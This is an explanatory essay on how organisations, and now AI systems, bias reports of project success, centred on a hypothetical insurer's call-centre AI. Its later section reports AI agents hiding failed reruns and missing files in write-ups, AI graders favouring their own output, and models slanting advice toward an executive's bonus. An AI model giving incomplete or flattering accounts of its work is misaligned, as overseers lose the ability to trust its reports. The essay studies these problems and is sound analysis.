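In a study published in 2009, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers to find out what leads managers to bias their reports. Optimistic biasing lowered the quality of reports, and better reports were associated with better project results. According to a summary by Keil and colleagues, misreporting depended on how powerful the executive in charge was, how well that executive communicated, and how much the project manager trusted them. The link with project results is harder to interpret, because bad reports can damage a project, but a failing project also gives its manager more to hide.

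Power matters largely because executives control careers. Keil and colleagues report in *Pitfalls* that a project executive's influence over a manager's future career options strongly predicted optimistic biasing. In another study they review, project managers said they would be less willing to tell the truth about a project that a senior manager had dreamed up and repeatedly championed. One interviewee called it "career suicide" to tell an executive vice president to abandon such a project. A team implementing an AI system that the chief executive has announced to investors would be in much the same position.

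In a survey of about 250 people who worked on state government projects, those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport, as were those with more appetite for risk. This fits the idea that people overstate results when they stand to gain from them. It doesn't prove that ambition is the cause, since ambitious people may seek out prominent projects where the pressure to report success is greater.

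Fear has a similar effect. In *The Silent Treatment in IT Projects*, Korzaan and Brooks (2015) found that expecting negative consequences predicted how inclined both men and women were to report a project's status, and the effect was stronger among men.

### CONFIRM: when staff speak and managers bury it

In 1988, AMR, the parent company of American Airlines, joined with Hilton, Marriott and Budget Rent-a-Car to build CONFIRM, a shared system for booking flights, hotels and cars. They planned to finish in June 1992 at a cost of about $55 million. According to Saltzer's (1996) *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, MIT teaching notes on a paper by Effy Oz, the project was three months late in February 1990 and a year late by October, a slip of nine months in eight months of work.

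In spring 1990, employees estimated that CONFIRM would miss its deadline and were told to change their estimates back to the original schedule. A year later, they had to make their timetables fit the schedule or lose their jobs. That summer, the project hired a consultant, whose review managers found too negative. They suppressed the report and fired the consultant. The project ended in July 1992 after costing $125 million.

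Senior executives said the true state of the project had surprised them, and blamed employees for not disclosing it in time. Saltzer's account suggests that the employees did disclose it, at least at first, but that the managers above them didn't pass it on. Those managers eventually lost their jobs for concealing it. Researchers often cite CONFIRM as an example of reluctance to report bad news, and much of that reluctance came from managers who had to relay what their employees had told them.

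The companies also disagreed about why CONFIRM failed. AMR sued its three partners and accused them of twisting the system to their own benefit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AMR Sues Network Partners* (1992), AMR claimed that the system was impossible to integrate because the partners had supplied only data specific to their own companies. Saltzer blames a technical choice that forced programmers to write in machine language, and thinks that honest managers would almost certainly not have delivered CONFIRM on time. The concealment probably just meant that everyone recognised the disaster later. At the insurer, a similar delay could be enough to cause harm, because the board might cut the 60 jobs in the meantime.

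### When decision-makers don't listen

Keil and Robey coined the term "deaf effect" in 2001, after information systems auditors told them of organisations that had ignored their warnings. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, tested why this happens. In the experiment, 105 undergraduates each played a project leader who had received a report of serious problems and had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it back for more testing. Participants were more willing to change course if they considered the report relevant. Whether they considered it relevant depended on how credible the person reporting the problem was, whether reporting problems was part of that person's job, and how risky the project seemed.

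The messenger also mattered in an earlier role-playing experiment by Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006). The messenger's credibility and gender both influenced whether participants thought the message relevant. Cuellar's later dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), adds that decision-makers are more likely to ignore bad news when they have an illusion of control or believe the organisation is highly political. A sponsor who is confident the vendor can fix anything, and who suspects the claims department has opposed the AI from the start, would be especially likely to dismiss a complaint about flood calls.

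In *Collaborative partner or opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) proposed that decision-makers would heed a warning from someone they see as a partner but ignore the same warning from someone they see as an opponent.

A firm that ignores bad news can end up putting more resources into a failing project, which researchers call escalation of commitment. People are more prone to this when they are responsible for the original decision. Suppose the insurer has spent $2 million on its AI, and another $500,000 might make it work in storm weeks, which would be worth $1 million. The insurer can't recover the $2 million either way, so it should spend the $500,000 only if the chance of success is above 50%.

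A sponsor who knows that the chance of success is 30% might continue anyway, to avoid admitting that the first $2 million was wasted. A sponsor whose team has falsely put the chance at 70% would also continue, but that would be a sensible decision given the information available. The accounts would show the same $500,000 in both cases, so telling the cases apart would require knowing what the team told the sponsor, and when.

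### How far the findings apply to AI

These studies deal with conventional IT projects, and most of the experiments measure what students say they would do. Park acknowledges that participants might not act as they said, and that the scenarios let them choose only between telling the boss and staying silent. On a real project, they could also work late to fix the fault, ask a colleague for help, or take the problem to the vendor. Some later studies used practising managers, including one that ranked the influences on reporting, but they still asked about intentions.

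The stories also leave out discovering the problem, which is probably the hardest step with AI. Participants in the vendor experiment read that the product had a serious problem. The insurer's team has to find the wrong answers among 100,000 calls a month, most of which sound fine. Experiments that begin after the discovery can't show how often an AI's errors go unreported because nobody noticed them.

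A false report about an AI's reliability can also go undetected for much longer than one about a project's status. A team can hide a delay only until the delivery date, when everyone sees that the product isn't ready, but an AI that is already answering calls has no such date. Park and colleagues suggest that managers encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to fix defects before delivery, which is harder to do when the system is already live. But each day that staff don't report a live system's errors, customers get more wrong answers, which might also create urgency.

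The error rate can also change after launch, as the vendor updates the software or callers ask new questions, so somebody has to decide how large a change counts as bad news. Suppose the team checks a fresh random sample of 400 calls each month and finds errors in 8% of them in June, 10% in July, 12% in August and 14% in September. Each monthly rise is small enough to be chance, so a team leader reluctant to report bad news could truthfully say three times in a row that there had been no significant change since the previous month. But the rise from June to September is too large to put down to chance. A conventional project can also fall behind gradually, but its team has a planned date to compare with.

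Many firms buy their AI from outside, and staff might be more willing to report its errors when the vendor is at fault. Park and colleagues add the condition that the vendor must not be able to hide the problem entirely. That condition may not hold at the insurer, which depends on its vendor's software to sort calls into solved and unsolved. It may also be unclear who is at fault. In the experiment, the faulty module belonged to either the vendor or the participant. But if a firm's AI misstates a policy, the vendor's model may have misread the policy document, or the implementing team may have given it an old one. A team that fears it supplied the wrong document has less reason to report the error.

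The general reluctance to pass on bad news is the finding most likely to apply to AI projects. Park reports that Tesser and Rosen's review found this "mum effect" across many settings, people and types of message, and nothing about AI seems likely to remove it. The influence of powerful sponsors probably applies too, because employees depend on their managers for promotion whatever software they install. The 60% estimate is much less likely to apply, because it describes high-risk IT projects of an earlier period, and even for those it depends on a model.

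Job cuts add a motive that is missing from Park's stories. At the insurer, an honest report of the AI's errors could save 60 people's jobs, which might encourage employees to speak up and tempt some of them to exaggerate. The call centre staff who take over when the AI fails are best placed to hear its mistakes, but a sponsor can dismiss their reports as an attempt to protect their jobs. If credibility matters as much as the deaf-effect experiments suggest, accurate warnings from these employees may have little effect unless someone with no job at stake checks the same calls.

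## How performance figures can hide errors

Even a checker with no job at stake who looked only at the dashboard would miss many of the AI's errors. Suppose the insurer's AI takes 100,000 calls in a month, and 70,000 of them never reach a human. Of those callers, 9,000 hang up without getting what they wanted, 11,000 call again about the same problem, and 6,000 get a wrong answer that nobody notices. If these groups don't overlap, the AI solves the problem on the other 44,000 calls. Its containment rate is 70% and its resolution rate is 44%. A board that mistakes the containment rate for the resolution rate will believe the AI solves 26,000 more problems a month than it does.

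The insurer can find the hang-ups in its call log and, by matching phone numbers, many of the repeat calls. Removing both leaves 50,000 calls that look successful, but the AI gave a wrong answer on 6,000 of them (12%). Asking callers whether the AI helped wouldn't find these errors. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes a "hard" resolution as one that usually requires the customer to confirm that the issue is resolved. But a caller who wrongly believes that their policy covers a burst pipe would still confirm this. An Intercom customer writes in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026) that people may confirm an answer and later discover that it didn't solve their problem. To count the wrong answers, somebody has to compare the AI's answers with the policy documents, at least for a sample of calls.

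The 44% could also be too low. If 3,000 of the callers who hung up had already heard what they needed, the resolution rate would be 47%. Some repeat callers may have received a correct answer they didn't like, such as that their policy excludes floods. An implementing team that argues for a higher number isn't necessarily hiding anything.

### One month, eight success rates

Suppose also that 12,000 of the 30,000 callers who reached a human asked for one before the AI had answered anything, and that 5,000 of the 11,000 repeat callers rang back within a day. The team could then report any of these rates for the same month:

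| What counts as a success | Successes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human took the call | 70,000 | 88,000 calls the AI had a chance to answer | 80% |
| The AI solved the problem | 44,000 | 61,000 contained calls, leaving out hang-ups | 72% |
| No human took the call | 70,000 | 100,000 calls | 70% |
| No human, and no repeat call within a day | 65,000 | 100,000 calls | 65% |
| The AI solved the problem | 44,000 | 70,000 contained calls | 63% |
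| No human, and no repeat call at all | 59,000 | 100,000 calls | 59% |
| No human, no repeat call and no hang-up | 50,000 | 100,000 calls | 50% |
| The AI solved the problem | 44,000 | 100,000 calls | 44% |

The 80% leaves out callers who asked for a person straight away. That may be a fair way to judge the software, which had no chance to help them, but it's a poor basis for cutting jobs because employees still have to take those calls. Intercom made a similar change, which Sher explains in *Update to Fin performance metrics*. The resolution rate for Fin, Intercom's AI, no longer covers conversations in which Fin had no opportunity to answer. This raises the rate without changing the number of resolutions. Intercom announced the change openly and considers the new rate more accurate, but a director who compares it with last quarter's could wrongly conclude that the AI has improved.

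Leaving out the hang-ups lifts the share of contained calls that the AI solved from 63% to 72%. Some of those callers gave up because the AI didn't help them, though a team could argue that others had dialled the wrong number. Excluding every hang-up removes the AI's failures with the callers who gave up, which makes it look more reliable than it is.

The time window matters because people don't all call back at once. If another 3,000 repeat callers ring on the second or third day and the last 3,000 after that, the share of calls handled without a human and not followed by a repeat call falls from 65% after one day to 62% after three, and eventually to 59%. When a report for June is written on 1 July, people who called on 30 June have had only one day to call back. Wrong answers that nobody notices until a claims handler refuses a claim fall outside all of these windows.

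The insurer also has to recognise the people who return. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) simulates bank call centres using historical call records and estimates repeat contacts as the share of callers who rang again within 24 hours. The records identified the caller in only half of the calls, so the estimate excludes the rest. If the insurer could recognise only half of its 11,000 repeat callers, the 59% would look like 64.5%. People may also return through another channel, for example by phoning after a chat. On Intercom's customer forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) reports finding no discussion of how to count such customers.

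When a firm counts calls rather than people, it can record one failure as several successes. If a policyholder calls three times about a leak, they might give up on the AI twice and reach an employee the third time. The AI solved nothing, but the first two calls count as contained because they never reached an employee, so its containment rate for this customer is 67%.

### Errors that never enter the count

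A team can also test the AI on cases that are easier than the real ones. Suppose 80% of the questions that callers ask are routine and the AI answers 95% of those correctly, but it manages only 40% on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.84.$$

If the team tests the AI on a set in which 95% of the questions are routine, it will score 92%. In a week of storms, when half the questions might be hard, it would score 68%. The team may have used mostly routine questions without meaning to inflate the score, because such questions are easier to collect and their correct answers are easier to agree on.

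Comparing the AI with employees after launch can also mislead. If the AI keeps the simple calls and passes on the difficult ones, the employees' average results will get worse even if each of them works as well as before, and the AI will look better by comparison. The calls it passes on may also take longer. Siddiqui and Perera assume in their simulations that such calls take staff up to 90 seconds more. At 90 seconds each, the insurer's 30,000 passed-on calls would need an extra 750 hours a month, roughly the work of five full-time employees, and neither the containment rate nor the resolution rate would show it.

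Employees may also correct the AI's mistakes without recording it. A claims handler who sees that the AI has entered the wrong date for a burst pipe will probably just change it. If 4,000 of the insurer's 44,000 solved calls depended on such corrections, the AI solved only 40% of all calls on its own, rather than 44%. Some of the employees who made the corrections may be on the list for redundancy.

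Software can also credit the AI with employees' work. Intercom once told customers that a conversation wouldn't count as resolved by Fin, its AI agent, if an employee replied after the AI. It corrected this in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, telling the user bosbeest that an employee's message doesn't by itself cancel the resolution. In another thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, one user complains that Fin gets credit for conversations in which staff intervened, while another understands that Intercom removes the credit if the customer talks to an employee within 24 hours. These are customers' impressions, but if people who use the reports disagree about what the resolution count includes, a board that sees it on a slide is unlikely to know.

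The choice of baseline can make worse performance look like an improvement. Suppose the insurer gets 12 complaints per 1,000 calls in a typical month, 20 in a month of storms and 15 after the AI goes live. The complaint rate is then 25% lower than in the stormy month but 25% higher than in a typical one. Managers may have approved the AI because of the stormy month, which would make that month the obvious baseline, but complaints would probably have fallen afterwards whatever they did.

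The insurer wants to know how the same calls would have gone without the AI, and even a well-chosen earlier month can only stand in for that. Siddiqui and Perera point out that a call centre sees only the outcome of the decision it makes. Their simulator replays identical calls under different plans, but it assumes both the share of calls that an AI voice agent takes off staff and the agent's effect on repeat contacts. The assumed share of calls ranges from 14% to 36%, based on a survey by the research firm Gartner, so the insurer's 70% looks high.

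A team can also lower the error count by blaming callers. Suppose a check does find the 6,000 wrong answers, and the team decides that in 2,500 of them the caller described the damage badly, such as by saying "flood" when they meant a leaking pipe. If the team files those calls under "customer error", the AI's error rate on the 50,000 apparently successful calls drops from 12% to 7%. But people with water coming through the ceiling often describe it badly, and an experienced employee would have asked another question. Some callers do give false information that would lead any system to a wrong answer, but if reliability includes hard and unusual cases, most of the 2,500 should still count as the AI's errors.

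### Social Security's seven-minute wait

Performance figures can be accurate and still leave out much of what callers experience, as at the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. Its figures measure telephone service, and nobody has published an error rate for its automated answers. The automation includes ordinary phone menus as well as an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions.

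The dispute began in June 2025, when Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff called the Social Security Administration's national number to see how long it took to reach an employee. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* says they waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes without a callback, although many of the calls dropped. The agency's published figure for that month was 13.3 minutes. Warren and the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, agreed that its inspector general should examine the numbers.

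The SSA Office of the Inspector General published the resulting report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, in December 2025. The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) and concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved.

They also explained that the main figure, the agency's published "average speed of answer", measures the average time that callers actively wait on hold before speaking to an employee. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers a callback. Anyone who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

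In September 2025, the average speed of answer was 7 minutes, but callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about 62. The average was lower than either wait because it counted each callback as a wait of zero. For example, if one caller holds for 19 minutes and two others wait an hour for callbacks, the average speed of answer is a little over six minutes. If all three chose callbacks, it would be zero.

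Waiting for a callback is less of a burden than listening to hold music, so there is a case for counting the two separately. The problem is that the agency describes the result as the time people wait. Its press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), says the agency reduced "the average wait time" to 7 minutes in September, and Nextgov notes that Bisignano and the agency have used the two terms interchangeably.

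The averages also leave out callers who never got through. About 25 million of the 94 million calls that year ended without service. In September, callers who abandoned the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, longer than those who got an answer. Hanging up also lowers the published average, because it shortens the queue for everyone behind them. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a heavily loaded call centre where losing 3.1% of callers cut the average speed of answer from 8.8 to 3.7 seconds.

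The "abandoned" calls include callbacks that employees never made. The agency cancels any that remain at the end of the day instead of carrying them over, so a person who spent the afternoon waiting for a callback could appear in the statistics as having abandoned the call. The audit doesn't give a separate total for these cases.

### Where the extra callers came from

The agency served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before. The inspector general's figures imply that automation accounts for all of that growth. Automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. That is an increase of about 31 million over the year, while total callers served rose by about 27 million. Employees would therefore have served roughly four million fewer callers than in the previous year.

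The comparison is rough, partly because the agency used a different phone system for most of fiscal 2024 and the auditors didn't check that year's data. For part of fiscal 2025, the agency also counted menu responses rather than calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then an office location was counted twice. The agency corrected the method in April 2025, and the auditors accepted the automated-call figures it reported from May onwards.

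A caller counts as served by automation if the automated system handles the call without passing it to an employee. This measure is close to a containment rate. The agency excludes people who hang up before giving a response or completing a task in the system, and there were 3.8 million of them between May and September. It can't tell from the count whether the remaining callers got a correct answer.

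The agency didn't offer its post-call survey to callers who dealt only with automation, who were about half of everyone it served. The survey asked, among other things, whether the agency had resolved the caller's issue, and 87% of those who answered said it had done so on the first contact. The agency collected feedback on automated services through its website, in a form that covers every kind of service. It told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls, which could reveal wrong answers, but the audit reports no error rate from those reviews.

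Staffing changed along with automation. The number of employees available for the national line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July, the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees to the phones each day, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. The auditors credit both the new phone system and the staff moves, but they didn't examine whether service in the field offices suffered. A manager who read only that automated calls had multiplied and waits had fallen might conclude that automation had made up for the loss of staff, without knowing that much of the summer's improvement coincided with the reassignment of field office employees.

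The size of the improvement depends on the starting month. The agency's press release compares 30 minutes in January 2025 with 7 in September, a fall of 77%. But January was the worst month of the year, at the start of a surge in calls that the agency attributes to a new law affecting more than 3.2 million beneficiaries. In September 2024, the average was 12 minutes, so the fall over a full year was still large, but about 42%.

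The agency's latest figures compare whole years, which avoids the problem of a single bad month. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes, down from 28 in fiscal 2024, with automated systems and call routing handling 40% of calls. It gives no hold or callback times to compare with the 5.6 minutes. Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) attribute the agency's gains partly to temporary staffing shifts, though Bisignano dismissed their criticism.

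### The measure that disappeared from the audit

The agency used to publish more of these numbers. In March 2025, its website listed 13 additional telephone measures, including the average time on hold and the average wait for a callback. In July, the agency removed everything except the average speed of answer, the number and share of automated calls, the total number of customers served, and the share of calls answered within given times. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov. Agency staff told the auditors that the choices reflected what a changing leadership thought most important for the public. The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year.

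After the audit, Warren said that Bisignano had "lied about call wait times", and Bisignano told Fox News that Warren had been "completely wrong in everything". The audit supports neither statement in full. The agency had calculated its figure correctly by its own definition, but Warren was right that people who wanted to speak to an employee usually waited much longer than that figure.

The Washington Post's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) reported in March that an unpublished draft of the audit had contained another measure, "total wait time", which was how long callers took to reach an employee. According to the draft, it averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. The document's revision history showed that this information disappeared after the agency reviewed the draft. The agency and the inspector general's office didn't respond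 to the newspaper's questions about the report.

The revision history, as the Post describes it, doesn't establish who asked for the deletion or why. An auditor might drop a measure because the agency found a fault in it, or because the agency disliked the result. Two people familiar with the meetings told the Post that the acting inspector general met Bisignano regularly and wanted to keep a good relationship. This makes it reasonable to suspect pressure but doesn't prove it. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* states a motive in its headline, but it relies on the Post's reporting and adds no evidence of one.

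The missing range does seem to have been arithmetically sound, because the figures that remained in the audit nearly reproduce it. If $A$ is the average speed of answer, $H$ the average wait of callers who stayed on hold and $C$ the average wait for a callback, then the share of callers who held is roughly $A/H$, since those who accepted callbacks mostly count as zero. The average wait for everyone who reached an employee is then about

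$$A + \left(1 - \frac{A}{H}\right)C.$$

For September 2025, with $A = 7$, $H = 19$ and $C = 62$, this gives 46 minutes. For January, with waits of 30, 100 and 152 minutes, it gives about 136 minutes. Readers could still have worked out roughly how long callers waited by combining three numbers from different pages of the audit. Senators, journalists and callers who read only the summary would have seen the 7-minute figure and a warning that callbacks counted as zero.

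## When AI systems check and describe their own work

An AI could also write the summary that the insurer's board reads. The software that answers the calls may note how each one went, another model may grade the answers, and a third may turn the grades into a report for the sponsor. Commercial products such as Zendesk's already use AI grading, with a language model deciding whether a conversation counts as resolved.

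If an AI system's account of its own work is too favourable and the team believes it, the board can get a false report even though nobody meant to mislead it. A team that suspects the problem can also pass the account on, and later say that it came from the software.

### Write-ups that leave out the failures

The research group Epoch AI asked two AI agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way of training language models, and then checked their accounts of the work (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

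Both agents wrote up their work as if it had gone better than it did. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote during the project that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that those methods had little effect or came from earlier work.

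Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which makes them resemble those of a human team that withholds information. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently.

The insurer could be misled in the same way. Suppose its AI answers 80% of test questions correctly, and an agent runs ten tests of 100 randomly chosen questions each. The best score will average about 86%, purely by chance. A summary that gives only that score will overstate the AI's reliability by about six points, and a team that never sees the other nine scores will have no reason to doubt it.

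An agent can also mistake its own error for a discovery. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. At the insurer, an agent might report that calls have become shorter because the AI solves problems faster, when a software fault is actually cutting callers off.

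OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. If an agent at the insurer summarised a month of complaints without mentioning that the file for the storm week was missing, the team could report in good faith that complaints had fallen.

It is harder to say how common the problem is. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a news report that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline omits what OpenAI compared it with. A rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than one from 20% to 40%. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers also complained that the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI believes some of those testers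 missed its last-minute improvements.

OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. A firm that runs the same model in its own software might have to write its own instructions, for example requiring every summary to list missing files, abandoned steps and the number of attempts.

### AI graders and their blind spots

A separate grader might catch what a summary leaves out, but AI graders can favour AI work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 in the hand grading, a gap that a manager relying on Epoch's index of benchmark results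 would have missed, because the two are roughly level there.

Better models may not solve this. In a study of 20 models described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that AI judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. These findings can both be true, since a model may prefer its own text without much favouring text from related models. Garg also found that training a judge to have a different character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, so a team that changes its grader could see a different success rate even if the AI's answers stay the same.

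At the insurer, self-preference may matter less than a shared mistake. If the answering AI and the grader both use last year's policy document, the grader will approve outdated answers. A grader that reads only the transcript may approve any confident answer that the caller accepts.

A grader can miss most of the errors even when its overall approval rate is close to the true share of correct answers. Of the insurer's 50,000 apparently successful calls, 44,000 (88%) received a correct answer and 6,000 a wrong one. If the grader approves 95% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, it will approve 45,400 calls, or 90.8%. That is close to the true 88%, but the approved calls include 3,600 of the 6,000 wrong answers.

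The insurer can correct the overall figure if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. If $m$ is the share of answers the grader approves, $s$ the share of correct answers it approves and $f$ the share of wrong answers it approves, then the true share of correct answers is

$$p = \frac{m-f}{s-f}.$$

Here, $(0.908-0.6)/(0.95-0.6) = 0.88$. To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to check some calls themselves, including calls that the grader approved. The correction stops working if a week of storms brings questions that the grader judges less well. It also doesn't show which approved answers are wrong.

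### Reporting to the chief executive

The implementing team's incentives can also influence the AI that drafts its report. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested whether models give different advice depending on whom they report to. They invented a company whose chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. Each model read about the bonus and then recommended how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or new equipment. Cancelling the research or the marketing would add $75,000 or $80,000 to that year's operating income but sacrifice later benefits. The equipment purchase wouldn't affect the year's operating income, so it served as a control.

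In half of the trials, the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000. Researchers So and Imas also changed two sentences in the model's instructions so that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external audit firm. They always asked the model for objective recommendations and told it to consider long-term value. They collected 5,757 answers from eight models and scored each from 0 for full funding to 100 for a complete cut.

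| The model reports to | Extra cut to research and marketing when the bonus is at risk | On a $75,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 points | about $6,100 |
| Board | 3.5 points | about $2,600 |
| External auditor | 4.3 points | about $3,200 |

So and Imas count only the difference between reporting to the chief executive and reporting to the auditor as loyalty, because some extra caution may be reasonable when a company is about to miss its target. That difference was 3.8 points. If the reporting line had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 6.5% of the time, so this evidence is fairly weak. The gap between the chief executive and the other two combined was 4.2 points, for which the same probability is 2.7%. For the equipment purchase, the risk to the bonus had no detectable effect.

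A follow-up with four of the models provides stronger evidence. The models always reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The prospect of a missed bonus increased the recommended cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 points when it was the other executive's.

Under the chief executive, five of the eight models (Grok 3 Mini, ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Seed 2.0 Mini and Qwen 3 80B) increased their cuts by between 9.5 and 18.8 points when the bonus was at risk. OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no such increase. Because So and Imas picked the models partly for their expected differences, five out of eight isn't an estimate for AI in general. They ran the main tests in April 2026, mostly on small or older models, and today's leading models may behave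 differently.

In another follow-up, So and Imas told the models how much future value the research cut would destroy. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor was 7.8 points, but mostly because putting the bonus at risk now made models reporting to the auditor cut less. It raised the cut under the chief executive by only 0.9 points. So and Imas had excluded DeepSeek R1 because its results went strongly in the opposite direction, and including it reduced the gap to 4.2 points.

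A reader of the advice might not notice the influence of the bonus. In one trial, the model calculated in its working that ending the research would secure the bonus, and noted that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. In the explanation it sent to the chief executive, it recommended ending the research and gave only business reasons, such as the departure of the lead chemist. So and Imas caution that this doesn't prove the model hid anything on purpose, since the explanation was much shorter than the working.

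Specific instructions helped more than general ones. When So and Imas told four models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the bonus's effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking the models to disclose any conflicts reduced the effect by about a quarter, though the uncertainty range included no reduction. Among the three models that had initially responded to the bonus, asking them to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference.

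These experiments by So and Imas tested investment advice rather than reports on AI reliability. Still, an AI that drafts the insurer's board paper could easily have access to the sponsor's targets, emails and bonus plan. The experiments didn't test human advisers, so the results can't show whether an AI would slant the paper more than an ambitious team leader would.

### When the author is an "AI employee"

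People may check a report less carefully if an "AI employee" appears to have written it. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested this with more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals, as Rogelberg (2026) describes in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. All reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. BCG told one group that a human employee had written it, another that an AI tool had, and a third that a named AI employee had.

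The people who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors, though Rogelberg doesn't say how large the difference was. They also felt less accountable for mistakes and were more likely to ask a colleague to review the work. Matthew Kropp, who led the research, regards this as shifting responsibility. A second reviewer might be useful at the insurer, but only if that person checked the calls instead of assuming somebody else had.

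BCG found that nearly a third of managers described AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth put AI agents on their organisation charts. Managers hoped this would make staff more willing to adopt AI, but participants in the AI employee group were no more willing and worried more about losing their jobs. An insurer that presents its board paper as the work of "Ava, our service analyst" might therefore reduce scrutiny of the paper without making staff any more willing to adopt AI. Kropp doesn't object to naming AI systems but says a person must remain responsible for the process.

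### What would make automated checks trustworthy

Automated checks can cover far more calls than people can. If the insurer's AI tells one caller in 5,000 to switch the electricity back on in a flooded house, that is 20 calls a month, and a random sample of 400 calls has only about an 8% chance of including any of them. An automated grader that read every call and caught 40% of these mistakes would flag eight, although staff might have to find them among thousands of other flagged calls. OpenAI already monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It monitors for misbehaviour by the model rather than mistakes about insurance, but this shows that checking every case is feasible.

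An AI grader also has no bonus to lose and no sponsor who controls its promotion, but someone still writes its instructions and decides which of its results to report. If the implementing team does both, it could try five sets of grading instructions and keep the most lenient, much as Epoch's agents reran their training until they got better scores. The team might sincerely believe that the most lenient set was the fairest.

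The insurer could reduce this risk by having someone outside the team finalize the instructions before any results come in, and by keeping a record of every run. The grader should have the current policy documents, and the insurer should regularly give it calls with known wrong answers to see how many it misses. A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each approve 60% of wrong answers independently, both will approve 36% of them, or 2,160 of the insurer's 6,000. If they make the same mistakes, both will approve 3,600.

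An AI that drafts reports needs a different test. So and Imas suggest giving a model the same task under supervisors with different incentives and measuring how much its recommendation changes. The insurer could request two drafts based on the same call records, one for the sponsor and one for internal audit, and repeat this several times because drafts also vary by chance. If the drafts for the sponsor consistently describe the AI as more reliable, the board shouldn't rely on them.

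## What job cuts do to the evidence of errors

The insurer needs people who know the right answers to test a grader, and some of those people are among the 60 whose jobs are at risk. Once they leave, fewer employees can recognise the AI's mistakes, and nobody does the same work by hand for comparison. Admitting that the AI is unreliable would also mean the sponsor admitting that the cuts were a mistake.

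### Who leaves, and what they knew

Suppose 1,000 policyholders a month call back after a wrong answer from the AI. The 50 most experienced employees trace the problem to the AI in 60% of the calls they take, and the other 150 do so in 20%. If everyone takes the same number of calls, the experienced group takes 250 and finds 150 errors, while the others take 750 and also find 150, so the insurer records 300 of the 1,000 errors.

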